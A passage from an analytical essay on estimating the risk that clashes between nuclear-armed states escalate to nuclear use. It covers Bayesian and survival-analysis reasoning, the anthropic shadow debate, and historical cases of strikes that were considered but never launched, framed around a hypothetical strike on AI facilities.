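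India and Pakistan also account for a disproportionate share of the conflict in the wider record. *No paradox here* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) scored the level of conflict between every pair of states for each year from 1954 to 2010. It found 44 nuclear-armed pairs, 25 of which had no conflict. India and Pakistan averaged 3.54 on the scale, while all nuclear-armed pairs averaged 0.25. On those figures, India and Pakistan produced about a quarter of all the conflict between nuclear-armed states but made up under 2 per cent of the yearly scores for nuclear-armed pairs.

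This also affects the calculation with two worlds, which assumed that the whole world is either robust or fragile. On that assumption, restraint between India and Pakistan is evidence about the United States and China. If each pair of states is instead robust or fragile independently of the others, three clashes without nuclear use raise the chance that India and Pakistan are a robust pair from 50 to 58 per cent. The chance for the United States and China stays at 50 per cent, because they haven't fought each other since both acquired nuclear weapons. The risk in their first clash therefore stays at about 5 per cent. The right assumption presumably lies between these two, since all governments have some of the same reasons to fear a nuclear war.

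Clashes can also change the ones that follow. Carnegie Endowment (2017) reported that after India's 2016 raids, some scholars argued that Pakistan's nuclear threats had proved empty. If India's leaders drew the same conclusion, each later clash was a harder test than the last.

To see how much this could hide, suppose the first clash carries a 1 per cent risk and each clean outcome emboldens both sides enough to double it. The five clashes then carry risks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 per cent. The chance that all five stay clean is

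$$0.99 \times 0.98 \times 0.96 \times 0.92 \times 0.84 \approx 0.72,$$

so we would probably see the record we actually have. But the sixth clash would carry a risk of 32 per cent, more than twice what Laplace's rule gives.

Governments can also learn caution from a clash. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline because they had found during the Cuban Missile Crisis how slow their communication was. If governments mostly learn caution, the early clashes were more dangerous than later ones, and the absence of nuclear use in them is more reassuring about the next clash than the formula implies. We can't tell from the outcomes alone which kind of learning has dominated.

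### A limit that may move between crises

Each clash is also a censored observation, because it shows only that the escalation limit is at least as high as the clash went. The calculation so far leaves out those levels and gives Galwan, which was fought with clubs and stones, the same weight as May 2025, when missiles were used. If we exclude Galwan because nobody thought it was near the limit, four clashes remain and the bound rises to 53 per cent.

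Medical researchers have methods for censored data, such as records of patients who are still alive when a study ends. These methods use the patients who died to estimate how long the others are likely to live. If no one has died, the standard estimate is 100 per cent survival up to the longest time anyone was observed, with no estimate beyond that. Applied to the clashes, with violence in place of time, the same method would put the chance of avoiding nuclear use at 100 per cent up to the level of violence reached in May 2025 and give no estimate for anything more violent.

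An attack that didn't lead to nuclear use shows that later attacks at the same level are safe, but only if the threshold for nuclear use stays the same. Suppose violence runs from 0 to 100 and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere on that scale. An attack at level 10 then has a 10 per cent chance of crossing it. If the threshold is fixed and the first attack doesn't cross it, every later attack at level 10 is safe. If each crisis sets a new threshold, every later attack at that level carries the same 10 per cent risk as the first.

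Five attacks at level 10 would all pass without nuclear use 90 per cent of the time if the limit is fixed and 59 per cent of the time if it moves. Five such attacks are therefore only slight evidence for a fixed limit, although the advice about a sixth attack would be very different in the two cases.

The threshold of violence at which a government would turn to nuclear weapons seems more likely to shift than to stay fixed. It surely depends on who is in charge, how the conventional war is going, and whether the government thinks its arsenal is about to be attacked. Pakistan's threshold on a calm day in 2019 could have been different from its threshold on the morning when Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base.

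### Zero wars and one disputed war

Some political scientists have tried to get round the small numbers by comparing nuclear-armed pairs of states with all other pairs. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war "precipitously drop" when both states have nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, note that earlier work implied such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war. Their reanalysis found no significant difference between nuclear-armed and other pairs, either in wars or in smaller conflicts. LSE (2013), in a summary of their replication, attributed the original figure to a computational error.

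Results like this are a known problem when one group in a study has no events. The software searches for the effect that makes the data most probable. If nuclear-armed pairs have fought no wars, a larger protective effect always fits slightly better than a smaller one, so no estimate is the best fit. The number reported when the search stops depends more on the software than on nuclear weapons.

A count of zero also makes the estimate depend heavily on how researchers classify Kargil. Many datasets count a conflict as a war once it has caused 1,000 battle deaths. Bailo and Goldsmith put the toll above 1,000, citing the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group. But India officially counts 527 of its own dead, so whether the total passes 1,000 depends on Pakistan's losses, which are disputed.

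The nuclear-armed pairs in Bailo and Goldsmith's data add up to 1,115 pair-years. Suppose, as an invented round figure, that other pairs fight one war in every 5,000 pair-years. If nuclear weapons made no difference, we would expect about 0.2 wars between nuclear-armed states, with an 80 per cent chance of seeing none. So if Kargil isn't a war, the absence of wars between nuclear-armed states is very weak evidence that nuclear weapons prevent them. Counting Kargil as a war would give these pairs one war in 1,115 pair-years, about four and a half times the rate assumed for other pairs. A few hundred disputed deaths could therefore determine whether nuclear weapons appear to prevent war completely or to cause it.

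Bell and Miller's data include too few nuclear-armed pairs to reveal even a fairly strong effect. Their finding of no significant difference therefore doesn't show that nuclear weapons fail to prevent war.

Bailo and Goldsmith object to the comparison in both studies. Most of the 13,813 non-nuclear pairs in their own data are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have no reason to fight and no prospect of nuclear weapons. Many nuclear-armed pairs are allies, such as Britain and France. Including all these pairs makes the sample look large but adds little evidence about rivals. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden*, raises a related problem with another of Bell and Miller's results, which suggested that nuclear-armed states become more aggressive towards others. That result relies heavily on using every pair of states.

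Bailo and Goldsmith used a different method to test the stability-instability paradox, which predicts a rise in smaller fights between nuclear-armed rivals. They studied India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. For each rivalry, they combined data from other pairs of states to build an artificial pair without nuclear weapons, then compared its later conflicts with the real ones. Only one of the three rivalries showed the predicted rise. The artificial pairs are a fairer comparison than a pair such as Botswana and Costa Rica, but the method measures only how often rivals fight conventionally. It can't estimate how often such a fight turns nuclear, because none has.

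### How long a peace has to last

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, used the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 to test whether the relative peace since the Second World War could be due to chance. He called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which put it in the top quarter. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939 and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. The rate had roughly halved, which at first looks like convincing evidence of a decline.

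Wars vary enormously in size, which makes an apparent decline in large wars hard to interpret. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that Americans' heights varied in the same way, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see a great many tiny people and might conclude that there were no giants left.

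To test whether the post-war peace could be due to chance, Clauset simulated histories in which wars never became more or less likely to be large. He kept the wars' actual starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the real ones. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a stretch at least as long as the post-war one with as few large wars. He concluded that the pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would reach that point only a few decades sooner.

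One can reasonably object that Clauset's 62 per cent is the chance of finding such a quiet stretch anywhere in the simulated history, whereas people chose 1945 because nuclear weapons arrived then and they had reasons to expect a change. By a rough calculation, the chance of five or fewer large wars between 1940 and 2003 is about 15 per cent if we fix the dates in advance and use the average rate over the whole period. This is stronger evidence for a real change than Clauset's figure suggests, though still not strong.

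Clauset's result also doesn't show that the danger stayed the same. He says that his model can rule out only a dramatic change, and that the small number of large wars is probably part of the reason the wait is so long. But even with 95 wars and a rate that had halved, he couldn't tell improvement from luck. The record of limited clashes has only five cases, and none of them involved nuclear use.

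### What theory and case histories add

People who trust the record can reply that nobody's confidence in nuclear restraint ever came from counting. Clauset partly concedes this in a Nautilus interview, *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, where he says that a model that included who fought, where and why might shorten the 100 to 140 years. An E-International Relations article (2022) based on Bailo and Goldsmith's research argued that the best available evidence is still that nuclear deterrence will hold. It cites both the absence of any nuclear war between nuclear powers and the logic of mutual destruction, which would be persuasive even if there had been no clashes.

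This is a good reply. A bridge engineer doesn't need 299 lorries to cross before she trusts a bridge, because she knows what steel does under load. Theory can also show which clashes should be counted together. In a 2015 model by the political scientist Robert Powell, which Bailo and Goldsmith build on, a challenger chooses how much force to use. More force makes the challenger likelier to win if the fight stays limited, but also makes the fight less likely to stay limited. If that is right, there is no single $p$ for all clashes, and it was a mistake to pool Galwan with May 2025.

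The history of a clash can be stronger evidence than its outcome. In the two-worlds calculation, five clean clashes favour the robust world by a factor of about 1.7. Suppose newly opened archives showed that the leaders in one clash refused even to discuss nuclear options. If such a refusal were four times as likely in a robust world as in a fragile one, the discovery would count as much as about 13 clean clashes. A document showing that officers had readied warheads without telling their president could be even stronger evidence for the fragile world.

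Bennett makes a similar case for studying close calls, since there is so little data for standard statistical methods. He doesn't expect this to produce precise estimates. Governments have strong incentives to hide close calls, so we probably know about only some of them.

Historians often read the same evidence in opposite ways. At Kargil, India kept its forces on its own side of the Line of Control, and Bailo and Goldsmith compare two well-known explanations for this restraint. S. Paul Kapur attributes it to the government's desire for international support, relying on a statement by India's army chief at the time. Sumit Ganguly thinks world opinion couldn't have restrained a government facing an angry public and an election, and infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons did. He acknowledges that he has no incontrovertible public statement to prove it. *Conditional restraint*, from CISAC,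 Stanford's security studies centre, argues that Kargil wasn't a case of nuclear deterrence.

Kargil supports the claim that fear of nuclear war keeps fighting limited if Ganguly is right, but it should hardly count if, as Kapur's general says, the fighting stayed limited for another reason. Ganguly's reading also depends partly on his existing belief that nuclear weapons have this effect, so we can't use Kargil as independent confirmation of the theory.

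A more promising approach is to split the path to nuclear use into steps and estimate each from whatever data exist. The early steps are common enough to study. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) analysed how the challenger opened, how the defender responded and what the challenger did next in 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. They found that states were more likely to answer restraint with restraint, and violence with violence, when the stakes were low. When a state feared grave damage or for its existence, its reply depended less on how the other side had behaved. If a strike on AI facilities raised such fears, the planner would have less reason to expect restraint in return for his own.

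This gives a rough idea of how often a violent opening brings a violent reply, based on far more cases than the five clashes. But none of the 300 crises ended in nuclear use, so for the last step, from conventional fighting to a nuclear weapon, we still have only theory and a record with no instances.

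## Whether survival itself biases the record

Anyone who estimates risk from the five clashes assumes that, if one had gone nuclear, somebody would have survived to record it. Many people who distrust the record say it suffers from survivorship bias, but they can mean different things. Some mean only that the record contains no nuclear escalation, which is true but isn't a bias. Others mean that a study of clashes that stayed limited has chosen its cases by how they ended. A few make the more radical claim that a nuclear war would have killed the people who keep the record, so nobody could have seen a record that included one.

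### Failures that didn't happen and failures left out

The record of fights between nuclear-armed states shows no nuclear use because none occurred, and that doesn't make the record biased. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. Anyone watching should become confident that the chance of heads is close to zero. Five clashes without nuclear use justify much less confidence because the run is much shorter, but a small sample isn't necessarily biased.

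A list of limited clashes leaves out any clash that went nuclear. The omission doesn't affect a description of the listed clashes, but it can mislead anyone who notices a feature they share, such as modest aims or a mediator, and concludes that it kept them limited. The political scientist Barbara Geddes demonstrated this problem in 1990. Scholars had noticed that the governments of fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan repressed trade unions, and had concluded that repression helped growth. When Geddes added slower-growing developing countries, she found that many of them also repressed unions, and the connection largely disappeared.

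Now imagine 100 clashes between nuclear-armed states, 90 with a mediator and 10 without. The numbers are invented.

| Effect of mediation | Clashes that go nuclear, of the 90 with a mediator | Clashes that go nuclear, of the 10 without | Share of limited clashes that had a mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps | 2 | 5 | 95% |
| It does nothing | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| It makes things worse | 18 | 1 | 89% |

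Somebody who studied only the limited clashes would find a mediator in about nine out of ten of them whether mediation helped, did nothing or did harm. With five clashes, they could not tell which was true. They would need to compare these clashes with ones that went nuclear, and there aren't any. Evidence from inside a clash, such as Pakistan's decision to hold back its Babur missiles, can show what a government feared, but not that acting differently would have led to nuclear war.

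Thomas gives an example that also leads into the more radical claim. David looks for ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none of them has ever had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, because he would have found some such centenarians even if it were unhealthy. But if he had picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young, and all ten had reached 100, he would have good evidence for it. The ten people could be the same in both cases, but the strength of the evidence depends on how he selected them. It isn't obvious which case is more like a species looking back on its own survival.

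### The anthropic shadow

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thought that our situation was like that of the centenarians David went looking for. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, set out a simple model of the problem. Suppose that a catastrophe had a probability $P$ of happening in some past period, and that people would have survived it with probability $Q$. Somebody is alive today if there was no catastrophe, which has probability $1-P$, or if there was one and people survived it, which has probability $PQ$. A survivor who looks back should therefore expect to find a catastrophe with probability

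$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

This is lower than $P$ whenever survival was in doubt. Dividing $P$ by it gives what Ćirković calls the overconfidence parameter:

$$\eta = \frac{1-P+PQ}{Q}.$$

His example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, which by one speculative account left only about 1,000 people alive. If such an eruption had an even chance of happening and people had a one in ten chance of surviving it, then half of all histories would contain an eruption, but only one in eleven of the histories in which people survived would, which makes $\eta$ 5.5.

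As $Q$ approaches zero, $\eta$ grows without limit. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom named the effect in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) and concluded that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone. For example, they say that the absence of a crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid in the last million years doesn't show that such impacts are rare, because nobody would have survived to find one.

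They list nuclear war among the threats to human survival but deal mainly with natural hazards, so applying their model to clashes between states is an extension of it. Take the fragile world, in which every clash carries a 10 per cent risk of nuclear use. The chance that at least one of five clashes goes nuclear is $1-0.9^5$, so $P$ is about 0.41. The chance that a survivor sees a clean record is

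$$\frac{1-P}{1-P+PQ}.$$

| Chance that observers survive ($Q$) | Chance that a survivor in the fragile world sees a clean record | Probability of the robust world after seeing one, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 62% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 52% |
| 0 | 100% | 50% |

(The table treats the five clashes as a single trial, which observers either survive or don't. If they have to survive each nuclear war separately, the 74 per cent becomes 76.)

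A lower $Q$ makes a clean record less surprising in a fragile world, so the record is weaker evidence that the world is not fragile. If nobody could have survived, the record is no evidence at all. But five clean clashes were not strong evidence to begin with, so the shadow can at most lower the 63 per cent to 50.

### Who would be left to keep the record

$Q$ depends on the wars that the past clashes could have become, not on the war that a future strike might cause. India took part in four of the five clashes, three of them against Pakistan. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill tens of millions within days, but historians in Nairobi or Toronto would survive to write about it. If $Q$ is 0.99, the chance of a clean record in the fragile world is still 59 per cent, and $\eta$ for the five clashes together is only about 1.006.

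Smoke from burning cities could cause famine far from the fighting. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a large nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, mostly by starvation, though other scientists dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Most of humanity would still survive. If $Q$ is the share of people who survive, and we set it at three quarters, the chance of a clean record rises from 59 to 66 per cent.

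The Soviet–Chinese fighting of 1969 is harder to judge. The Soviet Union had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads and China probably had a few dozen, and nobody knows whether the United States would have stayed out. A full war between the United States and the Soviet Union would have been far worse for record-keeping. Xia and colleagues estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would kill more than five billion people. The survivors might also include few people who think about this kind of question. A commenter in the online discussion *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too* points out that the bombs would have fallen on university towns.

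The correction therefore hardly matters for the South Asian clashes, but it could matter a good deal if someone cites the Berlin and Cuban crises, or the peaceful end of the Cold War, as evidence that nuclear-armed states know how to stop escalating.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) set a precedent for relying on cases that observers would have survived. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, they tried to estimate how often cosmic accidents destroy planets. They argued that they couldn't infer this from the Earth's own survival, so they looked first at other planets, whose destruction we would have survived to notice. They warn that the limit they calculated doesn't cover nuclear annihilation, but their method still applies here. Clashes between India and Pakistan are our closest equivalent to those other planets, but relying on those clashes means relying even more on two countries that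 wouldn't be involved in an American strike on China.

### The firing squad

Whether the anthropic shadow is real matters for the superpower crises, where $Q$ might be low. Philosophers had argued about a similar question for years before Ćirković, mostly to find out whether the universe's suitability for life needs an explanation.

John Leslie described a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every shot has missed. In Richard Swinburne's version, twelve marksmen fire twelve rounds each, and the prisoner says there is nothing to explain, because if they hadn't missed he wouldn't be there to think about it. Leslie and Swinburne both thought this was a bad answer, because the prisoner should suspect that the squad meant to miss.

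Suppose a man facing a firing squad thought beforehand that there was a one in 1,000 chance the squad would miss on purpose, and a one in a million chance he would survive if it meant to kill him. Once he finds himself alive, the odds are about 1,000 to one that the squad missed on purpose.

In 2004 Elliott Sober defended something close to the prisoner's answer, arguing that a bystander can learn from the missed shots but the prisoner has to take his own survival as given. The probability that he observes himself alive is then 100 per cent whatever the squad intended, so he learns nothing about its intentions. Jonathan Weisberg replied that Sober had treated the wrong fact as background knowledge. The prisoner knew about the squad before it fired and learned that he had survived only afterwards. He could even have written down beforehand what he would conclude if he lived.

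Weisberg seems right about the prisoner. But somebody born in 1990 never waited to find out whether the Cuban Missile Crisis would kill them. They have always known that they exist, so it is less clear that their existence can count as new information.

### Jack, Jill and the 5.5

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, gives an example about people born after the danger. Jack belongs to the latest of many generations on an Earth where volcanic eruptions sometimes kill everyone. Jill lives safely on Mars and has studied the Earth's whole history. She can obviously learn from the Earth's long survival that such eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about the Earth that she does. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which has no bearing on volcanoes. Thomas concludes that they should make the same estimate.

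Jack couldn't have found a fatal eruption in his past, but Thomas denies that this matters in itself. If Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes, she learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish. She can therefore learn something about small fish even though she couldn't have caught one in either case.

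Ćirković's figure of 5.5 is arithmetically correct, but Thomas thinks it is the answer to a different question. To see why, suppose Jack finds two eruptions in the last 22 generations, a rate of one in eleven. He knows that people survive an eruption only one time in ten, and he wonders whether the real chance of an eruption per generation is one in eleven or one in two.

- Among histories that people survive, two eruptions in 22 generations are about 15 times likelier if the real chance is one in two. This is the effect that Ćirković noticed.
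- But surviving for 22 generations at all is about 79,000 times likelier if the real chance is one in eleven.

Together the two comparisons favour one in eleven by about 5,000 to one. Jack would get the same answer if he ignored the danger to himself and just counted eruptions. Thomas says believers in the shadow neglect the base rate, meaning they use the first comparison and forget the second. If he is right, the probability of the robust world after five clean clashes is 63 per cent for every value of $Q$, including zero.

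Christopher King's *Anthropically Blind* objects instead that the shadow is reflectively inconsistent, which roughly means that people who planned ahead wouldn't want to reason that way later. Suppose there are two revolvers, one with a bullet in one of its six chambers and the other with bullets in five. You have to pick one at random, spin it and fire it at yourself, and if you live you have to do it again with either revolver. Your chance of surviving both shots is 36 per cent if you keep the same revolver and 14 per cent if you swap. So you should plan to keep it, and that plan makes sense only if surviving the first shot is evidence that you hold the safer revolver.

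A defender of the anthropic shadow can answer that evidence from survival is often useless. If you would only play Russian roulette with a revolver you already thought was safe, surviving can't change your mind, and if you refuse to play, you never get the evidence. That may be true of a government deciding about its own series of clashes, but it is less true of a leader who inherits the record of other people's clashes and is deciding whether to start one.

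### The assumptions that bring the shadow back

Whether the anthropic shadow exists can still depend on how we reason about ourselves as observers, for which philosophers often use one of two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from some group of observers. Under the self-indication assumption, you count your existence as evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist.

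Jessica Taylor's blog post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* applies both rules to the Cold War. She supposes that human nature and politics are equally likely to make a cold war very dangerous, with a 99 per cent chance of extinction, or less dangerous, with a 10 per cent chance. A billion people live before the cold war, and another billion live after it if anyone survives. The self-indication assumption is slightly more optimistic at first, because dangerous worlds contain fewer people. But for someone living after the cold war, both rules give odds of 90 to one that it was the less dangerous kind, the same odds a Martian would give.

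Commenters on *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too* change the result by adding more planets. Suppose there are 100 planets like ours, all with the same level of danger. One survives if the danger is high and 90 survive if it is low, so somebody is certain to survive a cold war either way.

| Assumption about observers | Odds that the danger was low, for somebody living after the cold war |
|---|---|
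| One planet, either rule | 90 to 1 |
| 100 planets, self-indication | 90 to 1 |
| 100 planets, self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | About 48 to 1 |
| 100 planets, self-sampling only from people who live after a cold war | 1 to 1 |

Only the last row gives the full anthropic shadow. It requires many inhabited planets, and we must treat ourselves as a random sample of the people who live after the danger has passed. Taylor calls this an odd group to choose. Someone who reasons this way learns nothing from the cold war before their time but would learn something from the next one they lived through.

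Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, uses a prison example to show how much can depend on the way an observer is selected. One block has two cells and another has six. A prisoner who discovers that his cell is numbered 2 has a one-half chance of being in the small block, because each block has one such cell. But if a warden picks a block at random, then a cell within it, and gets a number 2, the chance that he picked the small block is three quarters. The doomsday argument, which holds that humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think, relies on the warden's kind of selection. Garisto finds the assumptions needed for that conclusion somewhat unreasonable, but he argues that anyone who claims or rejects an effect of this kind must state their assumptions.

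Even the last row in the Cold War table depends on the war killing everyone. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with observing that people would probably survive a nuclear war and rebuild. If they did, then on dangerous planets most people who lived after the invention of nuclear weapons might also live after a nuclear war, and would find its traces. We find none except those of the two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, which is some evidence that our planet isn't one of the dangerous ones.

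People who still suspect that we are the lucky survivors of a very dangerous period can also look at near misses. A near miss kills hardly anyone, so it stays in the record however deadly the full war would have been. A commenter on Taylor's post suggests examining past crises in detail to find out whether they ended for ordinary reasons. If many of them ended by luck, we have reason to think the risk was high, even without appealing to the anthropic shadow.

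## What strikes that were considered and never launched reveal

Historians can study some strikes that were considered but never launched, because officials left evidence in minutes, memoirs and conversations with journalists. That evidence allows a partial test of the idea that states fight only the clashes they expect to contain. If the idea is right, leaders should have rejected the strikes that looked most dangerous, and the danger should have been their reason.

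| Strike that leaders considered | Who favoured it | Did the rival have nuclear weapons? | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States on China's nuclear sites, 1963–64 | President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy | Not until October 1964 | Magazine columns in 1963, documents from 1988 |
| Soviet Union on China's nuclear sites, 1969 | The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, according to a defector | Yes, but probably fewer than ten missiles and a few bombers | August 1969 |
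| India on Pakistan, 2001–02 | Senior officers and some ministers | Yes | The mobilisation at once, the strike plans from late 2002 |
| India on Pakistan, 2008 | The foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, among others | Yes | Mostly from his 2016 memoir |

The first two cases are the closest historical parallels to a strike on AI facilities, because the would-be attacker feared that the target technology would change the balance of power. India was considering a strike to punish terrorist attacks.

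### American plans for China's nuclear sites

Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be "intolerable" because it would so badly upset world politics. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that his administration did much more than talk about preventing one. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options ranging from sabotage and blockade to air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. That July a Pentagon official asked them to plan a conventional air attack. The plan they finished in December needed so many flights that they proposed considering a nuclear attack on the same sites.

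Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou without being shot down. He didn't want another Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961.

Nobody on the civilian side had analysed an attack in detail until Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did so in April 1964, after Kennedy's death. He thought it would remove a reason for India and Japan to build their own bombs, but he also listed several problems:

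- The United States might not have found all the sites.
- China would probably rebuild underground, so even a successful attack might gain only four or five years.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia.
- An unprovoked attack would cost the United States support abroad.

He had already concluded that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the military balance in Asia, which left less to gain from taking these risks.

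Robert Johnson also considered attacking the sites during a war that had already begun, for example if China intervened in Vietnam. Other countries would find this easier to accept, but it would take large bomber raids deep inside China. Beijing or Moscow could easily mistake these raids for the start of a major attack, even if Washington meant them as a "limited war action". Anyone planning a limited strike on data centres far inside China would face the same problem.

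On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather accept a Chinese nuclear test than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". Johnson agreed the same day, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

Burr and Richelson think Johnson held back mainly to avoid war with China. But he was also running for re-election on a peace platform, and his planners doubted that an attack would work for long. The options his advisers kept open are better evidence that escalation mattered. They were willing to explore a joint attack with the Soviet Union, and to consider an attack if the United States and China were already fighting. The Joint Chiefs had advised that Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and China quickly giving in. Johnson's advisers therefore found an attack on the same targets more acceptable when it seemed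 less likely to widen a war. Soviet help would also have made the attack easier to justify abroad, so this doesn't prove that fear of escalation was decisive. Soviet officials showed no interest in the idea in 1963 or 1964.

Since China had no nuclear weapons when Johnson decided against a strike, he can't have been deterred by Chinese nuclear retaliation. The nuclear danger came from the Soviet Union, which was still formally China's ally. The Chinese test also didn't end interest in an attack. In November 1964 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the sites would be worth bombing if the United States began heavy bombing of North Vietnam.

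American intelligence was also wrong about which site mattered. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb and thought Baotou was making the plutonium. The bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant that Robert Johnson thought was unfinished and might never work. By the summer of 1964, bombing Baotou could have started a war without stopping the test.

The public heard a version of this in autumn 1963, when the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote that Kennedy's inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China "by whatever means". But no one documented the discussions until the historian Gordon Chang did in 1988. McGeorge Bundy dismissed them that year as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", although records released later showed that he had led the effort. The National Security Archive (2001), the research institute where Burr and Richelson worked, called their article the most detailed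 account available when it appeared. It came more than 35 years after the discussions, even though US archives are unusually open.

### The Soviet soundings of 1969

By 1969 Moscow was the one talking about attacking China's nuclear sites. On 2 March that year Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri river. Gerson (2010) argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* that Mao meant the ambush as a single, limited blow to deter Soviet aggression. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told a commander that China was fighting a local border war and didn't want to expand it.

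On 15 March the two armies fought for nine hours on the island. The Soviet side used at least 50 armoured vehicles, about 10,000 artillery rounds and a rocket launcher it had never used in battle. Mao had picked a fight he expected to contain, as strategic selection predicts, but he had misjudged the Soviet reaction. The clash still appears in the record as limited.

Fighting broke out again that summer, and in August Soviet troops killed 38 Chinese soldiers in an ambush in Xinjiang. Soviet officials also began asking foreigners, including the communist parties of Australia, Finland and Italy, how they would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, put the question "point blank" to a State Department official over lunch. Nine days later Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, told reporters about the Soviet approaches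 to other governments but did not mention the one to Washington.

The best-known account of the debate in Moscow comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet official who defected to the United States and published a memoir in 1985. He wrote that Grechko wanted to use huge nuclear bombs to get rid of the Chinese threat for good. Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer, replied that a massive attack would mean world war, and that China would keep fighting after a small one. If Shevchenko was right, fear of escalation probably helped stop an attack, but the evidence is one defector's memory.

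Gerson found no evidence that Moscow had seriously contemplated a nuclear strike, though he allows that it may have given more serious thought to a conventional strike on the nuclear sites. He thinks Soviet leaders meant the soundings to frighten Beijing into border talks, which began that October. The Hoover Institution has published the opposite view, that Moscow was "seriously considering" a nuclear attack. The evidence that fear of escalation stopped Moscow from striking is therefore weak, because it isn't clear that Moscow was ever deciding whether to strike.

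If fear did restrain Moscow, it was mainly fear of an endless ground war against a country of 700 million people. Soviet leaders were less afraid of China's small nuclear arsenal, which most Soviet military specialists thought couldn't survive a first strike. Zhou encouraged the fear of a long war when he met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September. He said that if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear bases, China "would consider itself at war" and would fight to the bitter end. Zhou had every reason to threaten unlimited war whether or not he meant it, but his threat is the closest thing in the record to a statement of how a nuclear-armed state would treat a limited strike on its most important technology.

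The soundings were dangerous even if Moscow was bluffing. Chinese leaders became convinced that the Soviet delegation's flight to the border talks was cover for a nuclear attack, and most of them left Beijing. On 18 October the defence minister, Lin Biao, put China's nuclear forces on alert without first getting Mao's approval. It is the only time China has put them on alert. Lin's order included a type of missile that wasn't yet in service.

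### India in 2001–02 and 2008

On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament and killed nine people. India blamed militant groups based in Pakistan and sent about half a million troops to the border. According to Indian press reports from late 2002, the air force had been ready to bomb militant camps in Pakistan-administered Kashmir that January. India considered a larger attack after gunmen killed more than 30 people, many of them soldiers' relatives, at Kaluchak in May 2002. India began withdrawing its troops in October without having attacked.

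Kidwai's description of Pakistan's nuclear thresholds and the missile tests of May 2002 gave India reason to fear nuclear war. But India's main attacking forces also took about three weeks to reach the border. By then Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, had promised in a televised speech to act against the militants, and American diplomats were pressing India to wait. In June they brought Delhi a promise from Musharraf to permanently stop militants from crossing into Indian-administered Kashmir. Fear of escalation probably contributed to India's restraint, but scholars disagree about how much. The mobilisation may also have been partly a threat meant to make Washington pressure Pakistan.

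The evidence that fear of nuclear war held India back is weaker for 2008. That November, gunmen from the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba killed 166 people in Mumbai. Shivshankar Menon (not the political scientist who described the two-step logic) wrote in his memoir *Choices* (2016) that he had urged immediate, visible retaliation. The government decided it had more to gain by holding back. He explains that an attack would have united Pakistanis behind their army, turned world attention from the terrorists to another quarrel between India and Pakistan, and done little lasting damage to the militants. He adds that a war would have hurt India's economy during a financial crisis. Most of these are reasons to think an attack wouldn't have helped even if it had stayed limited.

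India's later behaviour supports this reading. It attacked Pakistan in 2016, 2019 and 2025 after attacks that killed far fewer people than those in 2008, although Pakistan's nuclear arsenal had grown considerably since then. If the nuclear danger had stopped India in 2008, it should have been at least as strong a reason to hold back in 2019. Changes in India's government and politics seem to explain the difference better.

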